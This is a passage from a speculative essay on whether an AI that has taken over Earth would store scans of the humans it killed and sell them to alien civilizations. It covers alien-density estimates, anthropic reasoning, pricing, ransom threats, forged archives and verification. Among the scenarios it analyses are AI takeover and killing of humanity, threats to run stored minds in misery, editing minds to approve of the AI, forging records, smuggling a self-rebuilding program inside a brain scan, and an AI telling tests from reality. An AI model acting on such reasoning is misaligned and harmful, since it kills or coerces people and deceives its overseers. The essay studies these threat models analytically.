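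The real uncertainty is far wider, especially about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a distribution that has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Their average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the fact that we have found nobody, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. Even with every factor except the origin of life set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still 32 percent.

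Our failure to find aliens raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 percent, and that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 percent. Failed searches for radio signals add only a few points. The highest figures rely on the observation that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, which is strong evidence only if settling a galaxy is practical. An AI whose own probes are crossing the Milky Way would know that it is, so its initial estimate of the chance that the observable universe holds no other civilization should be nearer to 85 percent than to 39.

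These figures are for civilizations that exist now, but the seller could also trade with one that starts a billion years from now. It can reach only a small part of the observable universe, but shrinking the region by a factor of about 22 makes little difference to an estimate that spans dozens of powers of ten. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a shorter version of the same argument. If we know almost nothing about the typical distance between civilizations, every power of ten is about equally likely. Only six powers of ten separate the radius of our galaxy from that of the observable universe, and there is no limit to the number beyond. Lacki, starting from a modified version of Tegmark's assumption, also concludes that we are very probably isolated.

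Hanson and colleagues' method can't produce an empty universe, because it assumes that our date is a typical one for a grabby civilization to start, and any rate that makes it typical also produces neighbours. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate take any value that the chemistry might allow. They don't use our date as evidence, and they treat life's origin on Earth as weak evidence, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life arose. The case for Hanson and colleagues' approach is strong if small stars have habitable planets, because our date is then surprising. If they don't, our date needs little explanation.

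### Reasoning from one's own existence

The disagreement is partly about anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people should infer from being the observers they are. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours theories on which more observers like you exist. The self-sampling assumption limits the pick to observers who actually exist in some group, which favours theories that make you typical of that group.

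Suppose one theory predicts 10 civilizations in some large region, one of them in circumstances like ours, and another predicts 10,000, of which 100 are like ours. Self-indication favours the second theory by 100 to 1, because it predicts 100 times as many civilizations like ours. Self-sampling, if it treats us as a random pick from all civilizations, favours the first by 10 to 1, because one in ten civilizations is like ours under the first theory and one in a hundred under the second.

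Cook applied both assumptions to a model that combines elements of Hanson's and Olson's, starting from a range of possibilities similar to Sandberg's. Under self-indication, he finds that we should be almost certain to meet many grabby civilizations, or at least to have many within our future reach. Under self-sampling, he is about 85 percent confident that there are none. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling too, and Cook suspects an error in their paper. In his own calculation, the easiest way to make us typical is to suppose that small stars have no habitable planets, which is enough to explain why we appeared when we did. If he instead assumes that those planets can support advanced life, self-sampling also makes neighbours likely.

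One of his most likely worlds under self-indication has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, or about 300 in a volume the size of the region Earth can affect. They already control 22 percent of the universe, and their light has an even chance of reaching Earth within about 1.5 billion years. Self-indication favors worlds with more civilizations only up to a point, because if civilizations were much more common, one would probably have taken Earth before humans evolved.

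An AI might avoid the dispute by asking which possibility to bet on. On some decision theories, an agent in a very large universe chooses for all its copies at once, so its choice matters more in worlds where it has more copies. Cook finds that a total utilitarian, who adds up welfare across everyone, should then act as self-indication recommends. Lukas Finnveden had taken a similar approach in 2019. A paperclipper with this kind of decision theory would bet the same way if it adds up paperclips wherever they are.

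Such a bettor also gives weight to worlds in which its own territory is large, where customers may come late. In Cook's example, a volume the size of the observable universe contains only about 150 grabby civilizations, or about seven in a volume the size of the region Earth can affect. The median date for their light to reach Earth is about 20 billion years from now. A stored archive might last that long, but an impatient AI wouldn't wait that long to sell it.

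### If there were no hard steps

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) has since criticized it. Carter had assumed that if intelligent life evolved easily, nothing about Earth would have delayed it, so our late arrival suggested that its evolution was hard. The paper argues that Earth itself caused the delay, because humans could not have lived here for most of the planet's history.

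The main example is oxygen. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of the present level to live permanently in a place, and an open fire needs about 88 percent. Oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, after about 91 percent of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals needed less oxygen, but they also had to wait for it. On this account, each development came after the environment first allowed it, and we live near the end of Earth's habitable period because the planet became suitable for humans late.

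Defenders of hard steps also point to developments that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Mills and colleagues suggest that other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, leaving no trace, or that the first to succeed may have filled the niche and kept the others out. They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model, and they leave open whether planets like the early Earth are rare.

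If Carter's critics are right, human-like life may be much more common than he thought, which could mean more customers for an AI selling stored minds. But the power law that makes humanity's arrival look so early would lose its basis, and Hanson's argument for neighbours depends on it. More civilizations would also make it harder to explain why we see no sign of any. Either few of them ever spread, in which case the AI would find few large customers, or they spread in ways we can't see, in which case it might have one nearby.

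### Civilizations that stay out of sight

We may not see expanding civilizations even if they are common and don't hide. The physicist S. Jay Olson modeled them before Hanson did. He assumes how often civilizations appear and how fast they expand, then calculates how many are visible from a typical place and how much of the universe is already full of life. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), he finds that we might see no civilization beyond the Milky Way even if a substantial fraction of the universe is already full, because, as in Hanson's model, fast expanders arrive soon after their light does. Olson later applied the self-indication assumption to the chance of seeing one, in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020).

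*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machine industry could spread through space without the galaxy-wide harvesting of starlight that astronomers have searched for. The absence of a visible frontier would then be weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson's numbers would still limit the density of such civilizations, because a dense population would probably have reached Earth by now. The paper favours searches for faint signs of technology and for artifacts, perhaps in existing photographs of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues also allow that alien territories might look only slightly different from empty space. In that case, we couldn't infer how fast they expand from not having noticed them, and astronomers might find their borders as long circular arcs in the sky.

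Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethics and the far future, describes what he calls "silent cosmic rulers", advanced civilizations that could already hold our region without showing themselves. Hanson's model excludes them by definition, because grabby civilizations visibly change whatever they occupy. If such rulers exist, the AI might meet them within years of leaving Earth instead of after hundreds of millions of years. But they might not be good customers, because a civilization that had watched Earth all along could have made its own records of the people there, and one with strong feelings about humanity could have stopped the takeover.

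Some civilizations may never leave home. In Hanson's model, there are R of these quiet civilizations for every grabby one, and R is unknown. We should expect even one quiet civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if R is above about ten thousand. For one to be active there now, R would have to be above about ten million, if each lasts a million years. The seller would come across some quiet civilizations inside its own territory, but they would also be poor customers. Each owns little more than a planetary system, and an AI that takes what it wants has no need to sell them anything.

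### How many neighbours, and how many buyers

Suppose the seller eventually meets n neighbours, and each of them is willing to buy with probability f, independently of the others. (The letter stood for a speed in the calculation of delay above.) The chance that none of them buys is (1 − f)ⁿ, which for small f is close to exp(−n × f). So the chance of at least one buyer is

1 − exp(−n × f).

With n = 6 and f = 1 percent, this is about 6 percent. If there is an even chance that nobody is out there, it falls to about 3 percent. Splitting the odds between six neighbours and none is a fair simplification because, in Cook's model, most combinations of the number and difficulty of hard steps lead either to almost no expansion or to a universe in which every region has an owner.

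Six neighbours is an assumption, since Hanson and colleagues don't report how many a civilization ends up with. Each territory would have six if all territories were equal cubes and only those sharing a face counted as neighbours. Irregular territories would have more. If points are scattered at random and every place belongs to the nearest point, a territory has between 15 and 16 neighbours on average, which raises the chance of a buyer to about 14 percent.

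Resale would widen the market beyond immediate neighbours. A neighbour that doesn't care about humans might still buy the archive, or take it on commission, if it expects someone further away to want it. The archive is information, so it can travel by radio at the speed of light, and the middleman keeps its own copy. If each civilization occupied an equal cube of space, 24 would lie within two steps of the seller and 62 within three.

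| How far the archive travels | Civilizations reached | Chance of at least one buyer | The same, with an even chance that nobody is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate neighbours | 6 | 6% | 3% |
| Two steps | 24 | 21% | 11% |
| Three steps | 62 | 46% | 23% |
| Five steps | 230 | 90% | 45% |

Selling an archive through a chain of middlemen would take time. If neighbouring civilizations started 2.5 billion light years apart, the fifth one along the chain would be over 12 billion light years from Earth. That is still inside the event horizon today, but an archive sent after the seller's first meeting would take tens of billions of years to arrive. If they started 370 million light years apart, the fifth would be less than 2 billion light years away. Each middleman would also want a share. If each kept half, a buyer three steps away, with two middlemen in between, would have to pay four times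 as much for the seller to receive the same amount. But if the first middleman paid in advance, the seller wouldn't have to wait for payment to come back from the far end.

The table also assumes that each civilization's wishes are independent of the others'. If 1 percent is instead the chance that advanced civilizations in general care about other species, they either all want the archive or none do. The chance of a buyer is then 1 percent whether there are six neighbours or 230. The truth is probably somewhere in between, which makes a long chain of resale worth less than the table implies. The chain could still raise the seller's price, since several interested buyers might bid against each other.

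### Choosing before the evidence is in

The AI has to decide whether to keep human minds at about the time it takes over. It will have little evidence about aliens by then, and it can't delay the decision until it detects a buyer. In Cook's example world with 7,000 grabby civilizations, the chance that light from one of them reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

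The AI could also improve its estimate in other ways. Most of the uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues found is about how life begins, which an AI with good laboratories could study directly. Large telescopes could look for gases that life produces on Earth-like planets around other stars, though Mills and colleagues expect these to be rare if the origin of life is a hard step. Signs of life on planets of small stars would be especially informative, because they would revive the puzzle of why we appeared so early, and with it the argument for neighbours. None of this would settle who is out there, and some of it might take years. An AI that had preserved the brains could wait for the results before scanning them, but it would have to decide whether to preserve them on roughly the evidence that humans have now.

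The AI's uncertainty about whether neighbours exist also affects how much it expects to lose by delaying. Suppose it gives even odds to an empty universe and to one as crowded as Hanson and colleagues estimate. Stopping for a year would lose it about three galaxies in the empty universe, but less than a twentieth of a galaxy in the crowded one, where it would lose a larger share of a much smaller territory. Nearly all of the expected loss therefore comes from the empty universe, while any payment has to come from the crowded one. If the AI assumes that neighbours exist when it estimates the price, it still has to count the loss in the empty universe. This hardly matters for storage, which takes few resources in either case, but it makes any delay for scanning harder to justify.

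## Who would buy, and at what price

If the seller meets a neighbour, the price depends on what that neighbour wants from human minds and what else it could get for the same payment. Rescuers would want the recorded people to live again, collectors would want humans for a zoo or a museum, and researchers would want to learn from them.

### Rescuers

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, comes closest to giving a price list. He proposes that if humans build an AI that shares their aims, they should later run simulations in which a misaligned AI takes over a planet like Earth, and reward the AI if it spares the people. An AI taking over the real Earth would have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. The rewards indicate what one human would give to save a planet full of strangers, though this is not a purchase. He would give ten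 planets if the AI left people alive and free, less a deduction for those it killed on the way. If it killed everyone but ran their uploads, he would give two, if the uploads had experiences like ours. He names no price for scans that nobody runs.

Soares, discussing a version of this plan in the comments, put the reward at one star. He also pointed out that the plan could work without simulations. Surviving humans could instead ask every misaligned AI they met whether it had saved a copy of its makers, and buy the stored minds from those that had.

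A star system is enough to pay for storing scans but not for a thousandth of a second's delay in making them. Some rescuers might pay far more. Matolcsi guesses that sparing humanity costs an AI at most one part in a hundred million of the universe. If humans had won and shared the universe equally, 80 of them could cover that with their shares. Two could cover the cost of a year's delay at Ord's rate of loss. A rescue fund therefore doesn't need a whole civilization's approval. Greenblatt similarly suggests in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a tiny fraction of powerful beings might be enough if each spent a non-trivial share of what it had. In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt guessed that evolved species control about half of all resources and would often pay something to save others like them. He thought the conclusion would probably hold if their share were only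 a thousandth.

Soares points out that aliens may not be kind, and that kind aliens have many other things to spend on. He made the second point about distant beings who might pay an AI to spare its makers, asking why they would choose humans over giant gold obelisks. The same question applies to aliens whose territory borders the AI's. Evolution may often produce creatures that care about their relatives and allies, but caring about an extinct species of strangers is a further step, and humans are the only example anyone can check.

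The second doubt applies more strongly to some kinds of kindness than to others. A total utilitarian buyer wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind whose it is. It would value eight billion restored humans no more than eight billion new people, whom it can make without paying anyone, so it would never pay for scans. Matolcsi accepts this about his own scheme. He says the utilitarian part of him has no interest in it, and that he would pay because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. A rescuer therefore has to believe that someone who has already lived has a claim that a merely possible person doesn't. Many humans believe this, but a utilitarian civilization might not.

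The amount also depends on whether each additional planet matters less to the buyer than the one before. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, argued in the same comments that humans don't mind giving away a small share because extra money soon stops helping them much. Beings who turn resources directly into whatever they value most might value every planet equally. He also doubted that a promise made now would bind anyone later, since an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought the adult would keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of the money. Aliens, however, never made such a vow, and they lack Matolcsi's motive, which is fear for people he knows. A civilization that never knew any humans would have to act from sympathy, or from the memory of having nearly lost to an AI of its own.

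A rescuer has no practical substitute for the people in the archive. Turchin proposed a strange one in a comment on Matolcsi's post. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches. Turchin suggested that if people in every branch created minds from random data, each dead person would on average reappear in some branch. Within any one branch this is hopeless, because a scan of 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes has about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits, so a random file would match it with a chance of about one in 2^(6 × 10¹⁶).

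Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this exchange took place, wasn't sure he should prefer saving humanity in other universes to recreating Earth as a reserve in a universe humans already controlled. Recreating Earth seemed a lot easier. A rescuer who took that view would build the reserve instead of buying the archive.

### Collectors and researchers

A collector wants a genuine specimen of a vanished species, alive in an enclosure or stored in an archive. A sample of people could be enough, and a collector would care less than a rescuer about whether they were happy. Its budget also has to cover every other species in the collection. If a civilization spent a millionth of its resources on museums and divided the money among 100,000 species, humans would get 10⁻¹¹ of its resources. That is a large sum, but most exhibits would be less interesting than the average star, and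 only a very generous museum would spend that much on each species.

Instead of stored human minds, a collector could use another extinct species, since a museum can do without any particular exhibit. It could also make human-like minds itself from human writing and genomes, if it can't tell the difference or doesn't care. By Yudkowsky's rule about the biscuit, a collector won't pay a galaxy for human minds, however much it might enjoy them, if it can get a substitute for a planet. If it insists on genuine records, the price depends on whether the seller can prove where they came from.

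Researchers would probably pay least. They might want to know how an evolved species reasons, organizes itself, or loses control of its AI. They could learn much of this from history and a small sample of minds, and the seller could run the experiments itself and send only the results. They could also produce the data themselves. Matolcsi mentions setting aside real planets where life would evolve and eventually build AI while tiny robots watched. A researcher able to wait a few billion years would never pay more for the archive than one such planet and the robots would cost it.

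The value of one more species also falls as a researcher collects data on others. The uncertainty in an average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the hundred-and-first species reduces it by only half a percent. Humans would be valuable to a researcher that had seen no evolved species but its own. This is the least attractive market for the people in the archive, because researchers might wake them only to run tests.

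### Selling something that costs nothing to copy

At first only the seller has the archive. Economists call books, software and recordings information goods because they are costly to produce once and cheap to copy. In *Information Rules*, Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian advise sellers of such goods to base prices on what each customer would pay, rather than on the cost of a copy, and to offer different versions to different customers. The seller could offer researchers a summary, collectors a sample of 8,000 people and rescuers the complete archive. Rescuers couldn't save money by buying the collectors' version, because it would leave out nearly everyone they wanted to save.

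Resale would undermine this arrangement. Suppose ten collectors would each pay 10⁻¹² of the seller's endowment for a copy. If none of them could resell, the seller would earn 10⁻¹¹. If the first buyer could make and sell copies, it and the original seller would undercut each other until the price was barely above the cost of transmission. The seller would then earn about 10⁻¹², and less if every collector waited for another to buy first. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1972 that the sole seller of a durable good faces a similar problem even without resale. After selling to the customers willing to pay most, it wants to cut the price for the rest, so customers who expect the cut will wait for it.

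Distance helps the seller with both problems. Two customers on opposite sides of its territory might be a billion light years apart, so a copy resold by one would take at least a billion years to reach the other. By then, the seller's probes on the far side could have made their own sale. The probes would also carry prices fixed before they left, so the seller couldn't cut prices everywhere if sales were slow. That makes it easier for buyers to believe a high price will last.

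Rescuers behave differently from other customers because each benefits from a rescue that someone else pays for. Once one rescuer has restored the people, the others have little reason to buy. A rescuer that values extra copies of happy people can make them from the first copy for free. So the seller can sell the full archive to rescuers about once, however many there are, and each may hold back in the hope that another will pay.

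### Interest over a billion years

Slow delivery changes prices even when shipping is free. Krugman analysed this problem in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (2010), a comic paper with serious mathematics that he wrote in 1978. In his model, a merchant sends goods to another planet, exchanges them for local goods and brings those home. The trip takes N years each way by the planets' clocks. If the ship moves close to the speed of light, less time passes on board, so the merchant has to decide which clock to use when calculating interest.

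Krugman shows that a merchant should calculate interest on a voyage by the planets' clocks, because a bond bought at home would grow by r a year whatever the ship's clock showed. If shippers compete and have no other costs, foreign goods must therefore sell at home for (1 + r)²ᴺ times their relative price abroad, where N is the one-way travel time in years by the planets' clocks. If N is 100 and r is 1 percent, that factor is 7.3. At 99 percent of the speed of light, only 28 years pass on board during the round trip. A merchant who calculated interest over those 28 years would get a factor of 1.3 and lose money.

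Over a round trip of two billion years, an annual interest rate of one part in a billion multiplies the required return by 7.4, and a rate of one part in a hundred million multiplies it by nearly 500 million. The higher rate would ruin most trade, but the seller of an archive keeps the original and ties up only a copy weighing about 1,600 tonnes. Even 500 million times that mass is a trivial share of the endowment. Interest matters much more for the payment. If the seller takes matter at the border and uses it there, it avoids the return trip, and the factor at the higher rate falls to about 22,000.

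Krugman also finds that interest rates on two planets become equal if investors can hold assets on both. A seller and buyer meeting for the first time have no shared asset market, so one may be much more patient than the other. An impatient seller might then accept a small payment immediately instead of a larger one later.

### The bargaining range

By the time the AI meets a buyer, it has already paid to make and store the scans, and walking away would not recover that money. It would therefore gain from any price above the cost of sending a copy, which is close to zero. The buyer would pay at most what the minds are worth to it. The range between these two prices is therefore very wide, and where the price falls depends on which side can hold out longer and whether either has someone else to deal with.

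Suppose a rescuer would give up to 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, slightly less than one person's share in a population of eight billion. If it holds 30 million galaxies, the largest territory Hanson and colleagues estimate, it would give at most 0.003 of a galaxy, or between 150 million and 15 billion stars on Ord's counts. If the buyer and seller split the gain equally, the seller gets half of this, 0.0015 of a galaxy.

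The seller has to decide whether to scan long before this meeting. Suppose it thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded, and that a crowded universe gives a 2 percent chance of such a sale. The overall chance of a sale is then 1 percent, and the expected income is 0.000015 of a galaxy. On those odds, a year's delay loses about 1.5 galaxies on average, so the expected income is worth delaying for only about five minutes.

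Five minutes is far less than the five days it would take to scan everyone just after takeover. It would be enough to scan about five million people, but that would be worthwhile for the AI only if the rescuer paid as much for them as for everyone. If the rescuer paid per person, scanning even a few people at that point would be unprofitable. The offer would easily cover scanning preserved brains later, when the same work would delay the AI by less than half a second.

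The price depends on how the rescuer and the seller split the gain from the trade. If the rescuer knows that the seller has no other customer, it may offer a single asteroid, and a seller that foresees this has little reason to make scans. A rescuer that wants other AIs to keep their victims' minds should pay more than it has to, provided those AIs can learn of the payment or predict it. Competition among buyers also raises the price. If two want the only copy, the winner has to pay at least what the other would have paid.

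### A glut of lost species

If most civilizations lose control of their AIs, there may be many archives and few rescuers. Soares made this point about a different arrangement in the comments on Matolcsi's post, arguing that beings willing to pay for every evolved species that destroyed itself would have "rather a lot of fools to pay for". He also suspects that whether a species survives its AI depends largely on how hard the problem is, which would mean many species fail for the same reasons.

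Suppose AIs overthrow a share q of all expanding civilizations and save an archive each time, and each of the remaining civilizations spends a fraction B of its resources on rescues. If all territories are the same size, the average payment per archive is B(1 − q)/q of one territory's resources. The table uses B = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Share of civilizations overthrown | Archives for each surviving civilization | Average payment per archive |
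|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 90 percent | 9 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 99 percent | 99 | 10⁻¹² |
| 99.9 percent | 999 | 10⁻¹³ |

Stored minds would therefore also sell poorly in a world where AI takeover is nearly certain. Resale would not help much, because every middleman would depend on the same few rescuers. Collectors and researchers would have even more substitutes than rescuers would, since a museum could choose the cheapest or most colourful of a thousand species. A thousandfold drop in price would still leave enough to pay for storage, but it would cut the five-minute delay to a third of a second, even before counting the smaller chance of meeting a rescuer.

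The glut might be milder if rescuers value variety or can restore many species together. Housing eight billion people takes a small share of a star system's resources, so rescuers could perhaps keep thousands of species comfortably. Their main expense would be paying sellers, and so many sellers would be competing for the same rescuers that each payment could fall close to the cost of transmission.

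### Ransom and repeat sales

After delivering a copy of an archive, the seller still has the original. It could ask the rescuer for a second payment in return for deleting the original, sell another copy to someone cruel, or run the minds in misery until the rescuer pays again. The rescuer bought the archive because it cares what happens to these people, so it may also care what happens to the other copies.

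An offer differs from a threat in what would happen without the deal. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares uses "threat" in a strict sense, for a proposal that leaves the target worse off than if nobody had made it, and that the proposer would have had no reason to make if the target were sure to refuse. Selling an archive of stored people is an offer. If the rescuer refuses to pay, the people stay stored, or the seller recycles the storage for a few more paperclips, and the rescuer is no worse off than if it had never met the seller. Proposing to run eight billion people in misery unless the rescuer pays is a threat, because running them uses energy and produces no paperclips, so a paperclipper would do it only to extract payment.

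Soares argues that agents who give in to threats receive more of them. Suppose 1,000 AIs holding stored minds are within reach of a rescuer, and each can threaten to mistreat its minds using resources equal to 10⁻¹⁵ of the rescuer's. If the rescuer pays 10⁻¹² of its resources to each AI that makes the threat, all 1,000 have reason to make it, and the rescuer spends 10⁻⁹, ten times its whole rescue budget in the earlier example. If the AIs know the rescuer will never pay, none of them gains by threatening. A policy of never paying works only if the rescuer really would refuse, even when it believes the threat.

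Refusing to pay is hard when the threat is real. Soares notes that an agent able to profit from seeming irrational might alter its own mind and hide the evidence, so that it really would carry out a threat that gains it nothing. A seller could make itself cruel in this way. If a rescuer made an exception for truly cruel sellers, every seller would have a reason to become one, so the policy has to cover them too. Minds may suffer as a result, and the rescuer who cares most about them will find it hardest to keep refusing. The argument also assumes that sellers can predict the rescuer's policy, which is a lot to assume of strangers.

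A rescuer who refuses to give in to threats can still pay for the release of people who would otherwise stay stored, while refusing any price for stopping mistreatment. The line is less clear if the seller announces that it will erase the archive tomorrow. Erasing it would free 1,600 tonnes of matter, which a paperclipper wants, so the seller could be telling the truth. But if the seller would otherwise keep the archive for later customers and names tomorrow only to hurry the rescuer, the announcement is also a threat. The rescuer would have to judge what the seller would do if there were no rescuer.

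A cruel buyer is a harder problem. If one would pay for human minds, the seller has an ordinary reason to sell to it, so the rescuer can't deter the sale by refusing to pay. Copies cost so little that the seller could also sell to both. To keep the minds away from everyone else, the rescuer has to pay at least as much as the seller could earn from all its other customers together. With the ten collectors above and no resale, that would be 10⁻¹¹, well within the rescuer's limit of 10⁻¹⁰. The rescuer would also have to guard against a seller that invents a cruel bidder, and against outsiders who pretend to be cruel in the hope of being paid to go away.

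Outsiders could also make threats by paying the AI to harm the people it holds. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says the results would probably be worse than death. Such threats could occur even if the AI had never planned to sell anyone, and an archive kept for honest trade would make them easier.

### Whether payment rewards takeovers

A civilization known to buy the minds of conquered species would give a powerful AI very little extra reason to conquer, even though paying kidnappers encourages kidnapping. A successful takeover gives the AI up to 30 million galaxies in Hanson's crowded universe, and the rescuer in the example pays 0.0015 of a galaxy, so the sale increases the prize by about one part in 20 billion. That would sway only an AI that was already about to take over. The prospect of a sale has much more effect on what the AI does with people afterwards, since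 scanning them takes few additional resources.

Selling stored minds could matter more to a weaker AI that can't hold a planet but could copy some brains and escape with them. It could also matter more to human criminals with good scanners, if buyers were close enough to reach. Paying per person could encourage sellers to create more people to sell. If rescuers paid as much for scans as for survivors, an AI that would have let people live for some other reason might scan and kill them instead. Matolcsi's prices guard against this, at two planets for uploads and ten for people left alive and free.

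He would also reward AIs that never take over. If an AI in one of his simulations could have deceived its makers but let them retrain it to share their aims, he would save a copy from before the retraining and reward that copy at least as well as an AI that took power and then handed it over to a successor aligned with humans. Rescuers who buy archives could do something similar and pay AIs that had cooperated with their makers more than any AI with scans for sale. That would cost them more, but an AI considering takeover would then have no reason to prefer selling scans.

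The rescuer's payment can't have caused a takeover that happened a billion years before the rescuer met the seller, and refusing to pay would only leave the people in storage. The rescuer's policy can influence AIs that have yet to choose whether to take over, but no announcement could reach most of them in time. Those AIs would have to guess how civilizations in general treat such sellers, so a single generous purchase would barely change the reward they expect from takeover.

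## How the goods and the payment could be checked

A rescuer that offers part of a galaxy for eight billion people would want some assurance that it will get them. At first, it knows only that an AI is offering it a very large file, and that the AI probably killed the people whose minds are supposed to be in the file.

### What a buyer would need to know

The buyer would want to find out whether these people ever lived, whether the scans are accurate enough to restore them, whether the seller has altered them, whether other copies exist, and how the seller has treated any copies it ran. An archive can pass some of these checks and fail others. The seller could make a flawless record of a woman who never existed, or accurately scan a real woman and then delete her memories of the takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt imagines an AI that rewires everyone's brain to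 approve of it, and counts this as a kind of death. A seller might find such editing useful because buyers would want to interview the people in the archive.

| What the buyer asks | Rescuer | Collector | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did these people live? | Essential | Only if it insists on genuine specimens | Only if invented people would behave differently |
| Are the scans accurate? | Essential | They need to look and act right | Depends on the experiment |
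| Has the seller altered them? | Essential | Matters if the change shows | Matters, because edits spoil the data |
| Do other copies exist? | Matters, because someone may mistreat them | Matters, because copies make the specimen less rare | Hardly matters |
| How has the seller treated them? | Matters | Hardly matters | Matters only if it changed them |

Many collectors would accept cheap forgeries. An AI that had learned from human writing could invent a few thousand characters with plausible childhoods, jobs and grudges, and visitors to an alien zoo would not notice the difference. Invented people would also suit a researcher studying how humans run a parliament, as long as they made the same mistakes as real ones. Rescuers would be the hardest customers to satisfy, because they want to save real people and even a convincing forgery is worthless to them. They are also likely to pay the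 most.

### If buyers can't tell fakes from real people

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when only the sellers know the quality of what they are selling. Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, in equal numbers at every value, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better remaining cars also refuse to sell, and buyers will pay only about $560. The same thing happens at every price, so no car is sold.

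The owner of a good car can keep driving it instead of selling it, but a paperclipper has no use for human minds and would sell finished scans at almost any price. Honest sellers would therefore drop out earlier, at the time of the takeover, by not scanning anyone.

Suppose an AI could expect to earn 1 unit from a genuine archive if buyers trusted it. The amount an AI would have to spend to make one ranges evenly from 0 to 2 units, because some AIs have rivals and some don't. Every AI that doesn't scan its makers offers a forgery. If buyers pay full price, half the AIs find scanning worthwhile. Buyers who know this will pay only half as much for an archive they can't check, so only a quarter of the AIs find scanning worthwhile, then an eighth, and eventually almost none.

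If scanning never costs more than half a unit, however, all AIs eventually find it worthwhile, even if buyers begin by believing that only one archive in five is genuine. At the price buyers will pay at first, 40 percent of AIs find scanning worthwhile. When buyers learn this, the price doubles and 80 percent do, and after one more round they all do. An AI that preserves brains and scans them later, when its industry is a million times larger, probably has costs this low, but one that would have to delay its expansion to scan probably doesn't. The risk of forgery therefore matters most in cases where the sale was barely worthwhile anyway.

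One remedy is for honest sellers to do something that a cheat would find harder. Michael Spence showed how this could work in hiring. If capable people find it easier to get a degree, employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. Honest sellers of human minds would need evidence that an AI could produce easily if it had really scanned people, but only with difficulty if it hadn't.

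### If the buyer has to see the goods first

Showing the goods also causes a problem. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without having it, and once it has the information it no longer needs to pay. Patents avoid this problem for inventions, because an inventor can describe a machine in public and still sue anyone who builds it, but there is no patent system between civilizations.

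Letting buyers inspect the minds before paying would hurt the seller most when the buyer is a researcher, who would get most of what it wanted by examining the data. A collector might be content with the few people it saw during the inspection. A rescuer might revive the thousand people it was allowed to inspect, but it would still want the almost eight billion left in storage.

The buyer could also send a software inspector into a sealed computer that holds the archive. The inspector would read everything, send out a single "yes" or "no", and then be erased with everything it had learned. The buyer would learn whether to pay without getting a copy. But the seller would have to trust the computer not to leak the data, and the buyer would have to trust it not to change the inspector's answer.

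Inspecting the goods could also be dangerous for the buyer. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that humans tell other civilizations never to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they have checked that no hostile AI controls the planet. It warns that such an AI could spread faster by radio than by ship if it persuaded someone to run a program that rebuilds it. A brain scan of 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes is large enough to hide such a program.

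A careful rescuer would treat the files only as maps of neurons and write its own software to run them. That would stop an ordinary computer virus, but a person whose beliefs the seller had altered could still do harm by talking. If humans had sent the warning, it would make rescuers more cautious about the files that contain human minds. The proposal accepts that the warning would also make aliens suspicious of later signals from Earth, even if humans had by then built an AI that shared their aims.

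### What the evidence could prove

A test's value depends on how often forgeries pass it. Suppose a buyer thinks one archive in ten is genuine. If genuine archives always pass and forgeries pass one time in a hundred, an archive that passes is 92 percent likely to be genuine. If forgeries pass half the time, it is only 18 percent likely to be genuine. The forger may be a superintelligence with hundreds of millions of years to prepare, so a buyer should hesitate to assume that forgeries rarely pass.

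A buyer could check whether the memories agree with one another. If each person knows about 150 others, the archive describes some 600 billion relationships, each from both sides. Two sisters should remember the same kitchen but differ on some details, as real sisters do. A forger that wrote each life separately would leave contradictions throughout the archive. Agreement would therefore show that the memories have a common source, but that source might not be Earth.

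The forger could simulate a whole society and then scan the people in it, whose memories would agree because they had lived through the same simulated events. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so simulating eight billion brains for 80 years on equally efficient hardware would take about 4 × 10²⁰ joules. That is about two thirds of the energy humanity now uses in a year, and the Sun gives off that much in about a millionth of a second. Simulating people's surroundings would take more energy, though the forger would need only as much detail as people notice.

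*Distinguishing test from training* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a similar problem, in which an AI tries to work out whether it is in the real world or a test. If the AI makes some brilliant stock trades, a billion human-level trades may follow in response. Its makers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but faking that many intelligent ones would be implausibly hard because their computing power is limited. An AI that controls a star system doesn't have that limit, so a buyer can rely on this kind of complexity only if it believes the seller was too weak to fake it.

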